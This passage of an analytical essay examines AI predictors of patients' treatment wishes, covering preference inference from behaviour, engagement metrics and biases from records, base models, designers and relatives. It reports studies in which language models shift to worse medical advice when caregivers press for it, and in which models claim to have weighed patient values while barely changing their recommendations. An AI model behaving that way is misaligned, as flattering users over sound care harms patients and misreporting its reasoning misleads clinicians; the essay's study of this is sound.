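Most children, unlike adults who lose capacity, have not yet formed a settled outlook for others to reconstruct. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old whose heart was failing as a side effect of chemotherapy for leukaemia. Doctors thought she would probably die within months without a transplant. She knew the consequences but refused, and insisted she would not change her mind. The case is based on a real girl, Hannah Jones, who later accepted a transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

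A predictor for children would have to forecast preferences that don't exist yet. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish between predicting what the adult Hannah would choose if she could visit the present and predicting whether she will later be glad of the decision or regret it. Most of the evidence concerns later gladness, and it is one-sided because researchers can ask adults who had a transplant as children whether they approve, but can't ask anyone who refused one and died.

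The decision can also shape the later preference. Some choices are self-reinforcing, because a young person makes the decision part of who they are, while others are self-negating, because the person will wish they had chosen differently whatever they chose. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a disputed claim that adolescents who take puberty blockers are more likely to go on to cross-sex hormones. This could be because the treatment influences their identity, or because clinicians correctly picked out those whose identity would last. The same figures fit both explanations, and they take no side. In Hannah's case, being allowed to refuse may have given her the room to reconsider.

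Even a reliable forecast of what a child will want as an adult would not have the authority of an adult's past wishes. An adult who writes a directive has a stake in her own future and hopes that others will follow her instructions, whereas the adult a child might become does not exist yet and cannot hold a right to decide for the child. Wilkinson and colleagues call it incoherent to overrule Hannah on the authority of an adult who will exist only if somebody overrules Hannah. They would use such predictions mainly as evidence about a child's best interests.

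The usual case for prediction is weaker for children. When an adult can't decide, relatives try to work out what the person would want, so a system that does this more accurately is an obvious improvement. Decisions for children are based on their interests, and it is unclear whether an 80 per cent accurate forecast of Hannah's later wishes would be better than her parents' and doctors' judgement of what is good for her. Someone would also have to choose which age to forecast. Her views at 18, her most stable views across adulthood and her views near the end of a long life might all differ, and any of them might be mistaken.

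Several people who spoke to Hannah thought she was mature enough to decide. If so, and if she has the same right as an adult to make a mistake, even a forecast that she would certainly regret refusing surgery would not justify forcing it on her. The most defensible use of the forecast is to show it to her and talk about it. For children who will never gain capacity, Wilkinson and colleagues reject prediction of this kind, because no adult with capacity has ever been in their position.

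### The self that people show to others

Every test so far relies on evidence of what a person thinks, and much of that evidence was meant for an audience. Several critics of personal predictors object to training them on social media for this reason. Rahimzadeh says many users post only the version of their lives they want others to see. Gligorov and Randall add that people may shape what they say in public out of fear of reprimand.

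Earp and colleagues accept much of this and would prefer interviews, questionnaires and health records. But they cite research in which people who felt able to express their "true self" on Facebook posted more often and shared more personal and emotional things. A developer might use these signs to judge whose posts to trust. They are a weak basis for medical decisions, because the research relied on users' own ratings of how well they expressed themselves, and people can post intimate things for effect.

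Their other, better reply is that advance care planning has the same problem, since a patient may stress her faith or her devotion to her family and say little about wanting freedom from either. That is surely true, especially with the family in the room. Critics therefore can't reject social media merely because people curate it, but the two sources are still not equally good evidence of what a patient wants. In a planning conversation, the patient knows that her answers concern her treatment, and she can take them back. Someone who posts a photograph of a mountain walk has not said whether she could bear to live without walking.

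People who choose carefully how to present themselves aren't always hiding something, either. A woman who presents herself as patient and devout may be describing the person she wants to be, and on Frankfurt's account that wish is central to her will. Alice presented herself similarly because she was afraid of her family, and a model trained on both women's messages might not distinguish the two cases. A doctor who suspects that a patient is afraid of her relatives can ask them to leave the room and then repeat the question.

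## What behaviour and text can reveal about what someone wants

Whichever test of authenticity a developer adopts, the system has to infer a person's wishes from what she did, said or wrote. Economists usually start with what she did. On the standard view, set out in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), choices reveal preferences, so a good recommendation must fit the pattern of a person's past choices. But choices also depend on how carefully she chose and how other people presented the options, and a record of choices alone can't separate these influences from what she wanted.

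### The same choices, opposite wishes

A common model gives the probability that someone picks option A over option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·Δu + b)))

Here Δu is how much more she values A than B, and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. If β is 0, her values have no effect on her choices. The last term, b, is the pull of the default, meaning anything that favours A regardless of how much she values it, such as habit or the way staff arrange her day. The earlier formula for discrete choice experiments is the special case where β is 1 and b is 0.

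Suppose a care-home resident spends 8 afternoons out of 10 in the television room and the other two in the quiet room. In a logit choice model, the log of those 4-to-1 odds, about 1.39, equals β·Δu + b, where Δu is how much more she values the television room, β is how strongly that preference affects her choices, and b is the effect of everything else. A designer who assumes that β is 1 and b is 0 gets a Δu of 1.39 and concludes that she prefers the television room. But perhaps staff seat her there after lunch unless she objects, and b is 2. Then, with β still 1, Δu is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and she prefers the quiet room. The same choices fit either conclusion, depending on what the designer assumes about the staff.

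A thousand afternoons would give a more precise estimate of the total, 1.39, but would not show how much b contributes to it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any values and any level of attention an observer attributes to someone, some set of defaults would produce exactly the choices she made. A larger model doesn't solve the problem, because it learns from the same choices.

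Xing treats β as attention, which helps to explain why an even split is ambiguous. A patient who picks each of two treatments half the time may value them equally, which Xing calls "hard because close". Or one treatment might suit her much better for a reason she missed in the leaflet, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". The standard method concludes in both cases that she values the treatments equally. When attention is already low, halving it also roughly quadruples the number of answers researchers need to learn which option she prefers.

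Uneven attention can even lead a model to rank options in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, a person values A most, then B, then C, but finds the difference between B and C by far the easiest to see. With suitable numbers, she picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent, so in every pair she usually picks the option she values more. But if she makes each comparison 100 times, B wins 128 times in total and A only 120, so a model that gives each option a single score ranks B first.

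Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on which of two chatbots had given the better answer. Circular patterns, which no set of single scores can reproduce, made up 4.2 per cent of the variation, when chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent. The excess is small, and inattention may not be the cause, because pooling votes from many people on many questions can also create circular patterns.

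The resident may not have had a real choice. If she can't open the heavy door to the quiet room, her afternoons in front of the television don't show which room she prefers. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a system with a wrong list of the available options can infer the opposite of what a person wants in the extreme case.

She might also go to the television room only because her friend sits there. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), standard methods can confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want for its consequences. A system that made this mistake would keep recommending television after the friend moved away. The daughter's evidence about the widow has the same weakness. Her mother accepted chemotherapy twice, but she told a cousin she was doing it to see her grandchildren grow up. A system that learned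 only that she accepts treatment would predict that she would accept the tracheostomy, even if life on a ventilator offered little of what she had hoped chemotherapy would give her.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even knowing what a person would do in every situation does not rule out any account of what she wants. The paper treats her behaviour as the result of a reward function, which records how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Its first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the values and produce the behaviour anyway.

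Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help identify what someone wants. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the resident's behaviour are among the simplest: she wants nothing and acts automatically, she wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake, or she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

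A sensible explanation would be that she likes quiet, dislikes making a fuss and sometimes forgets that she can ask to move. It is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each tendency is. Even if the observer found it, the opposite explanation, that she hates quiet and systematically acts against her own wishes, would be equally good and almost the same length.

Some of this argument is informal. The results require a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. But the reversal is enough to make the main point, because a hospital has no use for a rule that doesn't distinguish a person's wishes from their opposite.

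"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that, to infer what someone wants from their behaviour, an observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People make them all the time. A nurse who sees a patient pour salt into his tea doesn't conclude that he likes salty tea. Prediction is therefore still possible, but no developer can truthfully claim that a system learned a patient's values from data alone.

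This applies to text too, because writing an email is behaviour. The widow's remark that she would rather die than live like her friend is evidence of her wishes only if she usually meant what she wrote. For most people, assuming this is much safer than assuming they love whatever is playing in the room where staff have put them, which is a good reason to prefer text to records of other behaviour. But the assumption fails for someone like Alice, who kept telling her family what they wanted to hear.

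### How much harm a wrong assumption does

Every system needs assumptions about how people choose, so designers need to know what happens when these are slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that they always will be, because no realistic model can fully capture how preferences lead to behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias designed to do harm can make the inferred values arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so better psychology should lead to better predictions. It would still be hard to check whether those assumptions hold for a particular patient.

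When a system infers what someone wants from her behaviour, her irrationality may be less of a problem than a designer's failure to allow for it. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), systems that correctly modelled a person's irrationality could sometimes infer her values better than if she had been rational. Systems that wrongly modelled her as rational apart from random slips did much worse. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A system that models her as having seen both infers that the larger one can't be worth much more to her. A hospital could similarly misread a patient's agreement to surgery if nobody had mentioned palliative care to her.

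Recent work adds cases in which more observation would not help. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who learn from distorted experience. Suppose a resident enjoys 80 per cent of her trips to the garden but remembers half of the good ones as disappointing. Under their model, her choices would follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone with a perfect memory who enjoys 40 per cent of the trips. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody who sees only the choices can tell such people apart better than by guessing, however long they watch. Yet the two residents need different things. For example, photographs of good afternoons might help the first, while the second might prefer another activity.

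People who are still learning what suits them reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that, without stronger assumptions about how they learn, an observer can infer only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. This is a serious limitation for medical predictions, because the widow's doctors need to know how she would rank two outcomes she would never have chosen if she could have stayed healthy. Her lifetime of choosing better options may be little help in predicting that ranking.

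Designers usually give β, the parameter for how reliably a person's choices reflect their preferences, one fixed value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it according to how reliable each answer is likely to be. A care home could then give less weight to choices a resident makes when she is exhausted. Somebody would still have to decide which choices are unreliable, and might be tempted to discount the ones that seem unwise.

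### Clicks and wishes

Online services have far more behavioural data than any hospital, and they still face this problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps eating, even though the guest wishes someone would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and only the thoughtful side's preferences count as the user's own. This assumes a view about which preferences are authentic.

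After each video, the thoughtful side wants to see another with probability q. Videos are worth v each on average while it remains interested and nothing afterwards, and every video costs the user W, the value of doing something else. The impulsive side continues automatically with probability p after each video, even when the thoughtful side has had enough. The user therefore watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average before the thoughtful side is finished, and another p/(1 − p) before managing to leave. This gives

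expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

For example, let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8, with no impulsive watching. The average session is then five videos long and has a benefit of 5. The service could double its length in two ways. If it offered content that held the user's real interest for longer, raising q to 0.9, the benefit would rise to 10. If it made the videos harder to stop watching, raising p to 5/6, the benefit would fall to zero. Either way, the service would see an average of ten videos. If it raised p any further, the user would realise that visits were no longer worthwhile and stop coming, so engagement would climb steadily and then collapse. The service in this model wants users to be happy but wrongly takes viewing time as a measure of happiness.

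Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether a real feed differs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed that Twitter ranked by predicted engagement and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user these tweets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

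Overall, users rated tweets from the engagement feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed. But they rated the engagement feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so for political content, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. These differences are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

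Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Following stated preferences can therefore narrow people's view of the world, because some people want a narrower view. The gap between what people say they want and what they engage with can also be wider than on Twitter. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, and the results resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

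Some kinds of behaviour show what people want much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, while the values the algorithm amplified correlated slightly negatively with theirs (−0.15). Likes and reposts also matched people's values, but replies matched them much less well and, for Democrats, correlated slightly negatively with them.

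This is probably because people often reply in order to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that the platform has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an objection may count as strong interest. They analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and say that the explanation needs a causal test. The explanation is plausible, though, and developers of personal predictors should take it seriously. The widow may have written about hospitals mainly when something went wrong, so her emails may overstate how much she disliked them.

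### What narrows the gap

Several methods can separate a person's wishes from the other influences on her choices. All of them work only if the person can still make choices or answer questions, so they could help the care-home resident now but could have helped the widow only before her stroke.

Staff could test the two explanations of the resident's behaviour by seating her in the quiet room by default for a few weeks. If the default has no pull, she should still choose television 8 times in 10. If it has a pull of 2, which now favours the quiet room, the total becomes −0.61 − 2 = −2.61, and she should choose television only about 7 times in 100. This calculation assumes that the default pulls equally hard in both directions and that the experiment doesn't change what she likes.

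Researchers can also vary defaults across a group. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) describes a method by Goldin and Reck, who assume that some people always follow their own preferences and others always follow the default. Imagine that 20 per cent of care home residents leave when staff seat them in the television room, and 10 per cent leave when staff seat them in the quiet room. Under that assumption, 30 per cent follow their own preferences, and a third of them prefer television. The other 70 per cent stay wherever staff put them, so their behaviour doesn't show which room they prefer. Applying the one-third figure to them assumes that they have the same tastes as the people who move. This is doubtful, because the residents who never move may be the frailest.

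More forceful experiments can reveal more, but they quickly become unacceptable. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making a person's favourite option fail repeatedly. A biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. Detecting the bias took at least 16 rounds in their simulations, which they consider far too disruptive for real users. They would also strictly prohibit faking outcomes. The test could also fail to identify the resident who forgets her good afternoons.

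Asking for reasons is gentler. If the resident says she goes to the television room to sit with her friend, a designer learns which feature of the room matters to her. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses people's explanations to separate the feature behind a choice from others that merely accompany it. The method assumes that the reasons are reliable, and so far its developers have tested it only in simulations. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people judged the behaviour of trained systems without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons to the training raised scores from 33 to 65 per cent in one setting and from 23 to 67 per cent in another. But a simpler method, which combined the choices with a standard statistical constraint, did about as well as the full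 one. Reasons clearly provide information, but a system may not need them to learn what people like.

The most obvious way to learn what people want is to ask them, which assumes that they know and can put it into words. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described what they wanted in an interview and then compared a feed built from their answers with a standard one. They preferred the interview-based feed 40 per cent of the time and the standard feed 38 per cent, and they tended to feel strongly one way or the other. The interview worked particularly well for people with distinct preferences that they had previously failed to communicate. The widow might have been one of them, since she had clear views about nursing homes but never wrote them down for a doctor.

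Asking again later helps to separate a lasting wish from a passing one. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people, with a median age of 84, who had recently been acutely ill. They rated the importance of six goals at the start, after 12 weeks and after 24 weeks. Between 68 and 89 per cent rated five of the goals as important, including comfort, independence and staying out of hospital, but only 32 to 43 per cent rated extending life as important. Group percentages can stay steady while individuals change their minds in opposite directions, so a developer would need each person's answers over time.

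Asking someone repeatedly, like querying a model repeatedly, doesn't remove a bias that is present every time. If a resident's daughter is always in the room, ten identical answers may only show what the resident says in front of her daughter. A different answer is also hard to interpret, because it could be a slip or a real change of mind. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of the research, found 33 studies of why such preferences change or stay the same. In some of them, researchers asked the people concerned, and a nurse can do the same as soon as she notices that an answer has changed.

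## How training data, designers and caregivers bias the model

Before a system can assign a number to the widow's wishes, people have to record information about her, train a base model, choose the possible answers and type the question. Each of them can bias the result without meaning to. A careless entry in her file affects only her, but a bias in the base model or the list of answers affects every patient whose hospital uses the system.

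### Missing and slanted records

Most medical records contain very little about what patients want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) examined 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. An automated filter searched for notes about decisions that might depend on the patient's preferences and flagged 69, about one in 1,400. Nobody has validated the filter, and the notes came from community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators, not doctors. But even if the filter missed nine in ten relevant notes, they would still make up less than 1 per cent of the total. A predictor trained on such records would have many diagnoses and appointments to learn from, but almost no information about how patients weigh survival against independence.

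The gaps are also larger for some patients than for others. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, a conceptual paper without new data, argues that records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. For example, a retired solicitor may have sent her clinic hundreds of messages, while a farm worker who needs an interpreter has sent none. Because the base model fills gaps in a patient's data, its prediction of the farm worker's preferences would rest mostly on data from other people.

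Do-not-resuscitate orders show how training data could distort a recommendation. Ahmad cites research in which Black and Hispanic patients in the United States were less likely than white patients to have one. Some patients without an order surely wanted resuscitation, but others may have distrusted the hospital or never discussed the choice. A model trained on the orders can't separate these reasons, so it may learn that Black patients want resuscitation and predict this even for a man who would have refused it if asked.

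One possible correction is to recommend these orders equally often for every group, but Ahmad warns that this could erase real differences. Suppose 60 in every 100 patients in one group would refuse resuscitation, and 40 in every 100 in another. A system that has to recommend an order for exactly 50 in every 100 will be wrong about at least ten of them in each group, however much data it has about them. Ahmad would prefer to let a patient's cultural values affect the prediction while keeping out the effects of poor documentation. That is the right distinction, but to draw it, researchers would have to ask patients directly and compare the answers with the files, because the orders alone don't show it. Ahmad's list of audit measures also includes a gap of less than 5 per cent between groups' outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the warning.

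Clinicians' wording biases the model more subtly. Ahmad points out that terms such as "non-compliance" and "comfort care" reflect the institution's values. If a man misses dialysis because he has no transport and a nurse writes that he is non-compliant, a language model may treat this as evidence that he doesn't want treatment. Ahmad wants staff to record who raised the subject of resuscitation, in what language, and whether an interpreter or relatives were present. These details would also help anyone reading the widow's file, since "wants everything done" is much weaker evidence of her wishes if her daughter said it.

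A larger dataset would not remove this bias. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, an article about a 2026 paper by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, notes that health records reflect financial incentives, work pressure and an incomplete understanding of what patients prefer.

### What the base model brings

The base model has its own associations with particular kinds of people. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested this by varying the patient's described background but not the clinical details. Nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different backgrounds, and made more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's account of the study, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests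 for low-income ones. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models also recommended mental health assessments for some labelled groups six to seven times as often as the clinical facts warranted.

Basing answers on published research seems to remove only part of the bias. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) applied the same benchmark, with 100 cases and 20 labels, to OpenEvidence, a literature-based tool that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. The tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across groups. But it recommended mental health screening in 9 per cent of responses when the case had no label, 47 per cent for Black transgender women, and 78 to 87 per cent for homeless patients.

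These studies tested medical advice, and their results don't transfer directly to predictions of what people want. A patient's income should not change whether he needs a scan, but a predictor should give different answers for people of different backgrounds if their wishes differ. Some of the gap for homeless patients may even be defensible, because mental illness is more common among them. But a predictor could wrongly give one word in the file more weight than everything else. If "widow, 71" changes the estimate more than her email about the nursing home does, the system is mainly predicting what elderly widows in general want.

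In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested whether a large amount of personal data overcomes this bias. Each "digital twin" was a language model prompted with one real person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. In 19 new studies, 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions, giving 164 outcomes to compare, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

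For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated how well differences between the twins matched differences between the people, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average correlation was 0.197 with all the personal data, 0.145 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.080 with no personal data. The last figure is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. The extra data hardly improved a second measure, how close each twin's answer came to its own person's. On this measure, where 1 is an exact match, twins with all the personal data scored 0.748, twins with only the demographic facts 0.746, the model with no personal data 0.734 and random guesses 0.629.

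The two measures can diverge because a system can rank people correctly and still get each person's answer wrong. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. The full twins have the order right, but each of their answers is one point off, just like the demographic twins' answers. It would be little use to the widow's doctors to know that she values independence more than her neighbours do if the system is wrong about whether she would refuse the tracheostomy.

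Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, each of which could affect a medical prediction. The twins were too alike, with answers that varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the person it represented (0.252). This would pull predictions for unusual patients towards the typical answer, although supporters expect a personal predictor to help such patients most. The twins also stereotyped people, since their answers were closest to those of the demographic twins (0.132).

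Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, so a devout patient might get a worse prediction than an occasional churchgoer. The fourth distortion was ideological. Twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people they modelled. If asked whether the widow would want a computer involved in her care, such a system might lean towards yes for reasons unrelated to her.

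Finally, the twins were too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to avoid some well-known errors of judgement. A medical twin might therefore predict a patient's choice as if the patient understood survival statistics better than they really did.

None of the training questions asked what treatment a person would want when gravely ill, so twins built from answers about treatment might do better. An earlier study that built twins from two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. That is an easier test, because a model can score well by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with. Columbia DAPLab, a research group involved in the digital-twin work, describes a drawback of adding detail, a "blue-shift" in which richer descriptions of people lead to more politically progressive simulated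 answers.

### What raters rewarded

Peng and colleagues suggest that the ideological slant could come from the text the base model learned from, the human feedback its developers used, or the standing instructions they gave it. Their data don't show how much each contributes. Human feedback is a plausible source, because raters who reward considerate, well-mannered answers may also teach a model to predict that people will be that way. In the study, twins matched their humans less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and they seemed to choose that answer more often. If a woman would refuse the tracheostomy because she can't bear the idea of her son washing her, her twin could wrongly predict that she would gratefully accept his help.

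Training can also affect a model's default values, such as how aggressive its medical advice is. Basu measured this with two short cases, about a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case had 13 versions. One gave no preferences, and each of the other 12 added a sentence in which the patient took a side on one of six matters, such as whether quality of life matters more than its length. Four model families answered every version, for a total of 104 trials. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

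When the patient stated no preference, the average rating was 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, 3.0 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-5.2. When the patient expressed a preference, the rating shifted on average by only 13 to 27 per cent of the possible range, or about half a point to just over one point. Where the expected direction was clear, the models shifted that way 62.5 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet every output from every model included a statement that the model had acknowledged the patient's values.

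The highest and lowest defaults were 1.5 points apart, more than any model's average shift in response to the patient. On these figures, a hospital's choice of model could affect the advice more than the patient's own words. Two cases are too few to establish this, especially since each model rated its own advice and ran only once per version. A model that starts at 2 can fall only one point, so its small shift may partly reflect that starting point. Nobody knows how big the right shift would be, because chest discomfort may need investigation whatever the patient thinks about a long life. Still, an output that mentions the patient's values is poor evidence that those values changed the recommendation.

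### The designer's questions and thresholds

A recommendation also depends on who pays for the system and what they want from it. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious conditions. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so neither the man nor his doctor would have much reason to suspect that money had influenced the one they received.

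Designers also choose the possible answers. If the widow's system can only predict whether she would accept or refuse the tracheostomy, it can't show that she would want a three-month trial, or whatever her children could both live with. Ahmad's survey of moral traditions suggests that this would most disadvantage patients whose traditions involve others in such decisions. In Confucian ethics, end-of-life decisions usually belong to the family together, and Islamic ethics values consultation between the patient, relatives and doctors. For some of these patients, it may be wrong to ask what they would choose alone. Ahmad suggests that a system could help relatives negotiate, but a developer who applied a "Confucian" setting to every Chinese patient would be stereotyping again.

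To turn even an unbiased probability into a recommendation, somebody must decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Ahmad argues that wrongly withholding life-sustaining treatment is worse than wrongly giving it, and that developers should penalise wrongful withholding more heavily. Suppose they count it as three times as bad. If p is the probability that the widow would refuse treatment, withdrawing the ventilator has an expected harm of 3 × (1 − p), and continuing has an expected harm of p. Withdrawal is better only if p is above 75 per cent. If the estimate is 72 per cent, the system would recommend the tracheostomy to her son and daughter, while a system that treats both errors as equally bad would recommend withdrawal.

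Ahmad has good reason to treat the errors differently, since doctors can still stop treatment later but can't reverse a death. But unwanted treatment also does harm, and a family that has agreed to a tracheostomy may find it very hard to stop the ventilator six months later. The three-to-one ratio is a moral judgement. Doctors should know what ratio the designer chose, and the family should see the 72 per cent as well as the advice.

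### Who is typing

Relatives can bias a system without changing its data, by asking for what they want. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* with CareDistance, a set of 450 cases in elder care, paediatrics and veterinary medicine. For each case, clinical sources supported one course of action and showed another to be worse. In conversations of up to five turns, a simulated caregiver asked a model playing the doctor or vet what to do. Some caregivers asked neutrally, while others pressed for the worse option. Another language model judged when the advice first became inappropriate.

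Mishra and colleagues measured how often models switched to inappropriate advice, counting only cases in which the model had first answered a neutral question appropriately. When a caregiver stated a wish for the worse option, the switching rate by the fifth turn was 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points higher than in neutral conversations. It rose from 3.9 to 33.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 19.3 to 70.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When caregivers also stressed that the better care was hard to manage, as many exhausted relatives would, often truthfully, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate reached 65.2 per cent.

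Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice more often when caregivers kept asking for the worse option. It did so in 7.1 per cent of its first replies, but in 42.0 per cent of cases by the second turn. In one conversation, a parent asked again for acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who often spat up. The parent reported no new symptoms, but the model offered the medicine while still explaining its risks.

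The true effect may be smaller than these figures. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 conversations and both saw the same pattern, but on a matched subset they found increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with the judge model's 46.7. The conversations were also simulated, with caregivers who never dropped their request.

In 112 of the elder-care cases, Mishra and colleagues had either the patient or the patient's adult child make the same request. Inappropriate advice rose by 35.4 points when the patient asked and 33.4 when the child did, a difference well within the margin of error. This similarity is troubling because the two requests have different authority. A patient with capacity may refuse the better treatment, although she is still entitled to sound advice about it. Her child has no such right on her behalf, because substituted judgment requires the child to follow her wishes.

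The models also rarely tried to find out what the patient wanted, which a good doctor would do before the fifth exchange about her treatment. They asked, or recommended checking, in 2.4 per cent of the responses examined from neutral conversations and 14.1 per cent of those from conversations where the caregiver wanted the worse option. These figures cover one response per conversation, either the first inappropriate one or the last, so the models may have asked more often at other points.

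Basu's models changed their recommendations much less than those in CareDistance. The results are compatible, because Basu gave each model a single sentence about the patient's general values, while the simulated caregivers in CareDistance kept asking for a specific action. If both patterns hold in hospitals, a relative who keeps asking could influence the model more than the patient's own statement in the file. The widow's son might type that his mother dreaded machines, and her daughter that she was a fighter. After a few exchanges, they could have two different recommendations, each written as if it were about their mother. Relatives can also influence the model less visibly, through their answers to a questionnaire about the patient.

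### Doctors and relatives are biased too

Supporters of prediction can reply that the people who would otherwise decide are biased too. Relatives project their own values onto the patient, and doctors are influenced by theirs. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared 25 US doctors with 12 language models on 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. For example, holding a patient involuntarily in a psychiatric emergency might prevent harm but would violate the patient's autonomy. Chandak and colleagues used the doctors' and models' choices to estimate how much weight each gave to autonomy, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice.

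The doctors disagreed widely. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the doctors' pooled weights for the principles than most individual doctors were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6 and 13 per cent of the weight, compared with 43.7 per cent in the doctors' pooled weights. The exact percentages are sensitive to how the options were classified. When other doctors reclassified which principles each option served, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only half the models. The ranking of models by distance from the doctors changed much less. The doctors came mostly from academic hospitals, so they may not represent the profession, let alone its patients.

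So the reply is largely right about any single consultation, because most of these models were no more eccentric than a doctor with strong opinions. It is weaker when many hospitals use the same model. When Chandak and colleagues put each case to each model ten times, most models nearly always repeated the same answer, even on cases where doctors disagreed.

Suppose doctors split 55 to 45 on a decision facing 100 patients, and the patients' own wishes split the same way. If each patient sees a randomly chosen doctor and each doctor recommends the option he or she favors, about 50 patients get advice that goes against their wishes, including some from each group. If one model advises all the patients and always picks the majority option, 45 do. The model makes slightly fewer mistakes, but they all affect patients who wanted the less common option. Those patients could ask another doctor and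 might well get a different answer, but asking the same model again would probably not help.

A relative's bias usually affects only one patient, and a doctor who knows the family may notice it. But that relative may be the only person who speaks for the patient, whereas researchers can test a model on thousands of cases and measure its bias. This is an advantage of the model if somebody runs the tests and acts on the results.

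### Possible remedies

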